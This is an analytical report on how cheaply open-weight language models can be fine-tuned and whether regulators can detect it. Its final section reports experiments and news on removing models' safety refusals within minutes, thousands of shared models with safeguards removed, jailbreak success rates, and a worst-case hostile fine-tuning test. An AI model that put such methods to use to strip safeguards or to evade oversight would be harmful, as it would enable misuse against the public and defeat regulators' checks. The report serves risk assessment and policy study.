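# Cheap fine-tuning of existing AI models and whether regulators can detect it

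## What fine-tuning is, what it costs, and what a regulator could observe

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies and researchers use it to fit a general model to a particular job. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a language model on clinical notes so that it drafts better discharge letters. The same procedure can remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model, or give the model a dangerous ability it lacked. Laws and proposals for catching risky AI development early tend to rely on its scale, because the largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Fine-tuning often takes a millionth of that computation or less, so it is unclear what a regulator could still notice.

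### Weights, pretraining and open release

A language model is mostly a list of billions of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with incoming text. The program processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the weights through repeated rounds. In each round, the program predicts a batch of text, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which is called the weight's gradient. A part of the program called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights slightly and reduce the error.

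Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large and varied body of text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. All later training is called post-training, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

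The boundary between the stages is not sharp. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) distinguish fine-tuning from "continued pretraining", which uses larger and more general datasets. They concede that no set quantity of data divides the two, and they sorted research papers mainly by the terms used in each paper. A regulator who wanted to treat the two differently would have to define the boundary.

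If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can log what they do, refuse service or withdraw the model. An open-weight release gives that up. Anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, and as Miller and colleagues note, no outside organisation can limit or oversee the use unless the user chooses to run the weights on somebody else's machines. (Most such releases leave out the training data, which is why careful writers do not call them open source.)

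The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments.

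### Counting the computation

The usual estimate of training computation comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications), N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens the run processes. D includes a text's tokens each time the text passes through the model.

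The six is roughly the number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Computing the gradients takes about four more, two to carry the error signal back through the model's layers and two to compute the gradient of the weight itself.

In deriving the rule, Kaplan and colleagues left out various small terms and the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a model whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, by their formulas, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the prediction step only at about 98,000 tokens of context, so it adds little for ordinary documents. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, N means the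 weights in use. The rule covers a single training run and excludes the computation for failed attempts, for preparing data, and for generating the text that is scored in reinforcement learning.

Take a model with 70 billion weights and fine-tune it on 10 million tokens, something like 7.5 million words:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but real training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this speed, the fine-tuning takes one chip 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one chip about 500 years, or ten thousand chips 18 days. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $15 and the pretraining about $22 million. Both runs use the same weights, so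 this ratio of 1.5 million to one comes entirely from the number of tokens.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and the memory problem

Those three hours cover only the arithmetic. A single H100 could not do the job in the ordinary way, because the model would not fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the memory needed for full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weight itself and its gradient at low precision, plus the optimiser's more precise records. For 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill fourteen H100s before anything else is stored.

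Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and so holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, one for every 256 in W. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W, so engineers can add it to W and store the sum. BA can express only fairly simple changes to W, though a higher rank allows more complicated ones. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the changes fine-tuning makes are simple enough for BA to express.

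Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across a range of models and ranks. LoRA performed as well on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training, provided that it was applied to all the model's layers. It learned less efficiently when the dataset held more information than the added matrices could store. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies, roughly one bit per scored attempt. At that rate, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter (the trained B and A matrices) for a model of 8 billion weights has 3 million numbers.

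Freezing weights mainly saves memory. A frozen weight needs no stored gradient or optimiser records, so it takes up 2 bytes instead of 16. *LoRAFusion* reports an overall reduction of nearly eightfold. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

LoRA reduces computation much less, and descriptions of it often fail to distinguish the two reductions. The model still uses the frozen weights for every prediction, and training still passes the error signal back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. LoRA skips only the last step, computing a gradient for each frozen weight. For a square matrix with n rows and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token in full fine-tuning and 2n² + 6nr with LoRA. For the matrix above, that is 201 million against 135 million,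 a reduction of one third. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) reports the same three-to-two ratio.

Measured training times roughly match the calculated saving. Hu and colleagues went from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each chip, which is 25 per cent less time per token, and *FedQuad* (2025) reports a 30 per cent drop on a much smaller model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) claims that, contrary to popular belief, LoRA adds operations in training. The adapters do add some, but in the worked example they add under a million operations per token and save 67 million, so the claim looks wrong for the total at ordinary ranks.

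A better reason for doubt is that LoRA can need more rounds of training than full fine-tuning to reach the same performance. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model reached the same level with both methods. At rank 8, LoRA used 95 per cent as much computation as full fine-tuning, and at rank 64 it used 85 per cent. These figures are approximate because each setting was run only once.

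So LoRA cuts the compute for the 70-billion-weight example from 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP to 2.8 × 10^18 at best. That is a factor of 1.5, compared with the factor of 1.5 million that comes from using few tokens. Fine-tuning takes little compute because a pretrained model needs little new data, and carefully chosen data can reduce the amount needed further. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) got a better chatbot from 9,000 examples than from a different set of 450,000.

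The same paper is better known for saving memory in a second way, by storing the frozen weights less precisely. Engineers normally keep a weight in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues rounded the frozen ones to 4 bits and trained a LoRA adapter on top, which cut the memory for a 65-billion-weight model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, small enough for a single professional graphics card. They found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit training. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists about 43 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with 4-bit weights, so the job in the example does fit on one H100. *ModuLoRA* (2023) went down to 2 bits and fitted a 65-billion-weight model into 21.8 gigabytes, small enough for a 24-gigabyte gaming card, though only with snippets of text up to 128 tokens long. These savings mean more people own suitable hardware, but they don't reduce the arithmetic, since QLoRA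 expands each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying.

The table below gives the calculated figures for the 70-billion-weight model. The memory column includes weights, gradients and optimiser records, but not working space or the small adapters.

| Training run | Computation (FLOP) | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,120 GB | 14 (thousands, to finish in weeks) |
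| Full fine-tuning, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2.8 × 10^18 | 140 GB | 2 |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 2.8 × 10^18 | 35 GB | 1 |

### The early warning, and the case for cheap fine-tuning

A few months after QLoRA's release, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that falling fine-tuning costs would encourage malicious use and make oversight harder. They sorted the technical work into two kinds. The first lowers the cost of reaching a given ability through better algorithms, synthetic training data, LoRA or low-precision weights. The second lets several people split the cost, either by training one model across scattered machines with slow connections or by merging models they fine-tuned separately.

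Chan and colleagues' argument about misuse weighs how hard an attack is against what the attacker hopes to gain. For small groups that already want to carry out an attack, cheap fine-tuning does not change what they hope to gain, but it makes the attack easier if a fine-tuned model can coach them. Cheap fine-tuning also helps defenders. Chan and colleagues judged that attackers would gain more on balance, but admitted substantial uncertainty about how offence and defence would scale. Their warning was about later models, and they said that those of 2023 did not seem to help much with their own example, a chemical attack.

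The argument about oversight starts from cost sharing. If many dispersed and possibly anonymous groups can build capable models, somebody has to test each model for dangerous abilities. Good tests take experts, time and money. It would be hard to bill such groups for the tests, and a dedicated testing body might not keep up with the number of models. Three years on, this argument seems right, but it addresses the easier half of the problem because it mostly assumes that the testers know which models exist. A run like the one above also costs only $15, so nobody needs to share the cost.

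Chan and colleagues gave reasons but did not count cases of actual misuse. Casper and colleagues have since provided some evidence, reporting that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It is much less clear how much harm those models have done.

Chan and colleagues also describe the benefits of cheap fine-tuning. Safety research depends on it. Their example is the discovery of the "reversal curse", in which models fine-tuned on "A is B" fail to infer that B is A. Volunteers can use it to adapt a model to a minority language that no company would serve. Wide access to capable models also makes it harder for large firms and states to keep the technology's influence to themselves.

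Miller and colleagues found that 67 per cent of 258 papers that required access to open weights involved fine-tuning. In one, a team at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. The sample covers only published research, so it does not show what companies or hobbyists do. Still, it suggests that most of the fine-tuning an authority might detect would be ordinary technical work.

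### Four places to look

A regulator could try to observe the chips, the training run, the resulting model, or how people use that model.

Chips are the easiest to see at large scale. A pretraining cluster fills a building and draws tens of megawatts, and its owner has to buy the hardware from a handful of suppliers. The fine-tuning run in the worked example needs one chip drawing about 700 watts for three hours. That is about two kilowatt-hours, which a household oven can use in an evening. A register of large clusters would show who can pretrain a frontier model, but it would be almost no help in identifying who can fine-tune one, because anyone with a good workstation or a credit card can do it.

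The training run itself is visible mainly to whoever operates the hardware. A cloud company can read the power draw and memory use of the chips it rents out, and researchers have begun to measure how reliably these readings reveal training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service sees more, because the customer must provide the training data. When people fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines, no third party sees the run.

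*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists, as one remedy, logging training runs in a form that outsiders can verify and capping the computation available to workloads without such a log. But it also notes that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computation, well below any significant threshold for modified models (the European Union's is a third of the original model's training computation). A cap would have the same problem. To catch the example run, it would have to take effect after three hours on a single chip, and many harmless workloads are larger than that.

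Investigators can inspect the resulting model only if somebody publishes it. They can then test its behaviour and compare its weights with those of likely parent models. The published file may be very small. *FinLoRA* lists 22 million trained numbers for a rank-8 adapter on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 45 megabytes, which is easy to share but useless without the original model. The publisher can also merge the adapter into the original weights. The merged model is the same size as its parent and, as Hu and colleagues stress, runs just as fast, so neither size nor speed reveals the change.

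The last stage at which a regulator could look for fine-tuning is when a model is used, and for open-weight models this stage perhaps offers the least evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after a model is downloaded, its developer has no central point from which to monitor how people use or adapt it. It suggests indirect signals: patterns of abuse on comparable closed systems, checks on altered models that people host publicly, and warnings shared between organisations. It acknowledges that these can reveal kinds of misuse but do not make up for the lack of central monitoring.

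### Three questions that evidence has to answer

Detecting fine-tuning can mean establishing whether training happened, whether it was of a forbidden kind, or who did it. Evidence that establishes one of these may not establish the others, and claims about detection often do not specify which is meant.

Power readings from a rack of chips can help show whether the chips are training a model. They are unlikely to reveal the purpose, because teaching a model Welsh legal vocabulary and removing its refusals involve the same multiplications on the same matrices. The evidence needed to show that the training broke a rule depends on how the rule defines the offence. If the rule sets a computation threshold, an inspector needs a trustworthy count of operations. If it concerns what the model can do, the inspector needs the training data or a test of the finished model. Identifying who trained the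 model usually requires records outside it, such as a cloud account, the username behind an upload or a seized computer. Comparing weights may show that a model descends from a particular Llama release, but millions of people could have downloaded that release.

Forbidden training jobs are harder to detect because they are rare. Suppose that a cloud company's customers run a million training jobs in a year, of which a hundred are forbidden, and that a detector catches all hundred but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent jobs. It would produce about 10,100 flags, of which about one in a hundred would be correct. An authority with enough staff to investigate 500 randomly chosen flags a year would find about five of the forbidden jobs. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic about the detector's accuracy.

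## Teaching a model to reason from a thousand examples

The $15 run in the previous section was only a calculation. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford University and elsewhere, did a real run of almost the same size, described in *s1* (2025). The resulting model solved about twice as many competition mathematics problems as the one they started from. They were looking for the simplest way to make a reasoning model, which writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI had released a well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier without publishing its method.

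### The s1 run

The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer each one and show its working. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher.

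They then cut the set down in three steps. First, they removed failed requests and badly formatted answers, which left 51,581 questions. Next, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, neither larger than the one being trained, answered correctly, which left 24,496. Finally, they sorted the questions by subject and chose most of the final thousand by picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning.

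Training on the thousand examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours. The examples contain 4.7 million tokens and the run went through them five times, so by the 6 × N × D rule:

6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7) ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Alibaba pretrained the model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 770,000 times as much. Seven hours is rather long for 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP. It means the chips ran at 18 per cent of their theoretical speed, less than half of what a well-tuned run gets. Even so, the chips cost $14 at $2 an hour, or $35 at $5. (Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, guessed about $6 at the time, which would need a price below $1 an hour.)

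The team trained other copies of the model on different selections from the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level).

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
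| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 with the longest working | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three steps | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the model solved 8 problems before training and 15 after training on the chosen thousand examples. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as training on the chosen thousand, and the resulting model solved one more problem. A model trained on a random thousand solved 11. With so few problems, some of these gaps may be luck, but random selection also led to lower scores on the two larger tests.

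The best-known s1 result, 17 AIME problems solved, relies partly on a trick that needs no training. When the model is about to stop, the software adds the word "Wait", and the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. This accounts for two of the nine extra problems solved.

The 7 chip-hours don't include choosing the examples, which the comparison with random selection suggests improved the results considerably. Assuming each of the two Qwen models wrote 1,000 tokens per question, their attempts at the 51,581 questions took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly as much as the training. The 7 chip-hours also leave out generating Gemini's 59,000 answers, the comparison runs and the researchers' time.

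An outside observer would have had little evidence of the training. The chips used roughly 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Google was in the best position to detect the work, because the team sent tens of thousands of questions through its service, but a detector based on volume would also flag the many ordinary customers who send that many. The team also published the thousand examples, so anyone can now repeat the training without sending Google any questions.

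### From Alpaca to a nine-dollar run

Cheap distillation first drew wide attention two years before s1. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) spent under $500 on 52,000 example answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and under $100 on training a 7-billion-weight model from Meta. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

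The judges were five of the student authors, and the questions were mostly everyday requests such as emails and social media posts. Alpaca also gave the wrong capital for Tanzania in a fluent answer. Critics soon argued that such training improved only the style of a model's answers, and Chan and colleagues described the dispute as unsettled in 2023. That criticism is harder to apply to s1, because a model cannot answer an AIME problem correctly just by writing fluently.

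By April 2025 the advertised price of a reasoning fine-tune had fallen to $9. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning with LoRA to a model with 1.5 billion weights, using two mid-range chips at $1 an hour each. The best version solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 7. The $9 covers training until that version was saved, plus one evaluation of it. But the team had to train past that point and test several saved versions to find the best one, which brought the cost to $31. Together, all the experiments in the paper cost $526.

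Even the $526 excludes the cost of making the starting model, into which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already distilled its large reasoning model R1. R1's post-training cost $294,000, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), which introduced another small reasoning model, VibeThinker-1.5B, that November. VibeThinker took 3,900 hours on H800 chips, or just under $8,000 at $2 an hour, and scored 74.4 per cent on AIME 2025. MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion weights and cost $535,000 to post-train, scored 74.6 per cent. So for about $8,000, a very small model can be made to roughly match a much larger one on a narrow set of problems.

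*Puro-2B* (2026) argues that cost figures like these mean little unless researchers state what they counted. The cost most often left out is data. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes training more than 40,000 LoRA adapters, including some that gave an 8-billion-weight model a hidden topic in 42 seconds for 2.4 cents each, at December 2025 prices. The paper's cost tables exclude $120 of generated text for another task. The $40 reported in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) covers $30 for the teacher's examples and $10 for another model to score the student's attempts, but not the researchers' own chips.

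Teacher data is also getting cheap. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the cost of 5,000 example conversations at about $75. The researchers ran the teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, on four of their own H100s. When developers run an open-weight teacher themselves, no company receives the questions, so regulators lose the one good observation point in the s1 case.

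Fine-tuning can cost much more than a millionth as much as pretraining. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that it costs $26,000 to pretrain a 4-billion-weight model and $100 to fine-tune it on 500,000 examples, a ratio of 260 to 1. The ratio is lower for small models and large fine-tuning sets.

The other big omission is labour. Alpaca took just under two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). AI agents can now do part of this work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a pretrained model, a target test, one H100 and ten hours, but no training data or starter code. At $2 an hour, the chip costs $20, plus the agent's fees. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported that under these rules Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9 per cent overall across seven tests and Grok 4.5 scored 23.5. These agents can give someone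 without a skilled team a usable result in ten hours, though they cannot yet replace such a team.

### Low-rank training and rented services

LoRA lets many of these jobs run on modest hardware. Recent comparisons on reasoning tasks mostly support the finding by Thinking Machines that it can match full fine-tuning. In *AdaMame* (2026), LoRA scored 60.6 per cent on a multilingual mathematics test, against 59.2 for full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), it reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024.

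In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), however, LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning on two programming tests after nine passes through the data at rank 8, possibly because so small an adapter could not hold the changes the training required. *Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, documents the opposite problem, reinforcement learning runs that collapsed once the rank passed a certain point. Even when the two methods score equally, they leave weight matrices with very different structure, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025). That difference could matter to an investigator comparing a published model with the models it may have been built from.

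Customers no longer need to own or even configure the chips. Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its models included Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights. By autumn 2026, the largest model on offer had 2.8 trillion. The next table shows the price of a job the size of s1, with 23.5 million training tokens, at the autumn 2026 rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

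| Model | Weights, total | Weights used per token | Price per million tokens | Cost of an s1-sized job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $96 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $752 |

These figures cover one LoRA run that works the first time, and exclude data and testing. The figures for a real job would differ a little because each model divides text into tokens differently.

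### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen had already been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that the thousand examples only activated this ability rather than teaching it. One can object to nearly every result above on the same grounds, that small training runs bring out what pretraining already supplied and add little that is new.

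Researchers usually test the idea by giving the model many tries at each problem before fine-tuning. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem on average once in 20 tries, its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96 per cent. Training that only makes occasional successes reliable will therefore raise pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@64.

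That is often what happens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given up to 64 tries, the untrained model solved all of them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) roughly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science tests by sampling from the untrained model in a better way.

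*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent while training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. A method for solving word problems would not fit in 26 bytes, so it must already have been in the model. Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because in another set-up in the same paper the model scored 88 per cent on the same test without this training.

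Pass@k can also overstate the untrained model's ability. GPQA questions have four options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends checking a sample of the successful attempts for valid reasoning.

The evidence that training can teach a model something new comes largely from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In one experiment that Qu reviews, a model learned two functions, f and g, but never saw them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), and the skill of combining functions carried over to new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning can assemble simple steps into chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

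*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had included a little of the task and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Pretraining data includes a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming, so studies of those subjects tend to find that reinforcement learning adds no new ability.

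Qu proposes to predict the outcome of training from two measurements of the model beforehand: how often it produces a complete solution, and whether it can do each step separately. If it can do both, training makes its successes more reliable. A model that knows the steps but never combines them may learn nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never earns a reward. In Qu's experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for such models to start learning. A model that can't do the steps needs further data to learn them.

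Most of this debate is about reinforcement learning. Distillation differs because the teacher can provide solutions the student would never have found by itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher enlarges the set of problems a model can solve when given many tries.

The s1 results fit both accounts in part. Training on 59 times as many examples gained only one more AIME problem, which suggests that the examples were not teaching new mathematics. But changing the teacher from Gemini to R1, with the same thousand questions, raised the GPQA score from 59.6 to 63.6 and MATH500 from 93.0 to 95.4, though AIME 2024 did not change. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a Qwen model of the same size used 800,000 examples and reached 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, so a thousand examples had not exhausted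 what the model could learn from a better teacher. The objection seems right about where most of the ability in a $14 run comes from, but wrong if it means that cheap training can never go further.

### A budget that buys more each year

The objection implies that cheap fine-tuning cannot create an ability from nothing, but a regulator still has to worry about what the finished model can do, whichever stage of training supplied the ability. If the starting model largely determines how capable the finished model can be, the same small budget buys a more capable model whenever somebody releases a better starting model.

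Two fine-tuning runs that use the same amount of computation can have quite different results, and a rule based only on computation will treat them alike. Alpaca used 52 times as many examples as s1 and more chip time (24 A100-hours against 7 H100-hours), but it produced a model that could write pleasant emails, while s1 produced one that could reason. s1 had a stronger starting model and a stronger teacher, and a count of fine-tuning FLOP includes neither. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance. They also found Qwen models easier to improve than Llama models at every update size, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

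The results depend on the starting model, which helps regulators because pretraining is much easier to detect than fine-tuning. Before a strong model's weights become public, testers could spend a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it, or sample it thousands of times, to estimate what capabilities others will soon bring out in it. Qu's two measurements are a version of this for tasks with checkable answers.

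Such an estimate would be a minimum because, as Qu points out, a model that fails in every sampled attempt may still succeed in a later one. The estimate would also go out of date, because developers keep releasing better teacher models after the weights are public. R1 came out in the same month as s1, and the s1 team got a better model from the same weights and thousand questions just by swapping in R1's answers.

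## How open-weight models hold up under hostile fine-tuning

Removing a model's refusals takes less training than teaching it to reason, because the model already has the knowledge to answer and the training only has to stop it from refusing. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, for under $200 on a single chip. Their version refused about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two standard tests. Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported in *Badllama 3* (2024) that undoing the safety training of a newer Llama model took a few minutes on one chip for the 8-billion-weight version and under an hour for the 70-billion-weight version.

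### Removing refusals in 2026

Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, mostly by adding another stage of training before release. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that attackers can undo current versions in minutes with dozens of examples. The compute required is consistent with that. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 250,000 tokens, a generous estimate for dozens of examples, takes about 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under five minutes for less than 40 cents.

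In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with nine methods, running 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They excluded trials that cut the model's general-knowledge score by more than a tenth, since a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is little use to an attacker. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

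The 40 trials affect the price because an attacker who does not know the right settings has to pay for some failed runs. The total is therefore a multiple of what one good run costs, but it is still small for the models in this experiment, none of which has more than 8 billion weights.

The results also suggest caution about new defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of hardening methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Outside testers have broken the best of these methods within several hundred steps.

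Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to train one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. One uploader claims that an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, describes a company that rents out models with their safeguards already removed, and mentions tests in which removal took under ten minutes. Mills's article is a short item on a minor news site and is weak evidence by itself, but the ten-minute figure is consistent with Volkov's measurements.

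Government testers now assume that users can remove a model's refusals. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. When nothing in the request sounded malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI tested only the model as released, and describes its results as a lower bound because anyone running the model on their own machines can remove the refusals.

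Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude, the closed model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, though CAISI's warning about self-hosted models is consistent with the result.

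Outsiders mainly see the models people upload. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available a month later. A search by label finds only what uploaders declare, and it cannot distinguish a criminal from a security tester. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, argues that the resulting model is just an "answering machine" and that nothing about how people will use it follows from that. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that distributing the finished models to everyone is different.

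### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The harm a model can do once it stops refusing depends on its capabilities, which hostile fine-tuning might also increase. OpenAI tried to measure this increase before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its own model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

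They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At $5 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 200,000 H100-hours, or a thousand chips for about eight days. That is 5,000 times the budget of the 2023 experiment on Llama 2-Chat. (It is the imagined attacker's budget, and OpenAI's own spending may have been quite different.)

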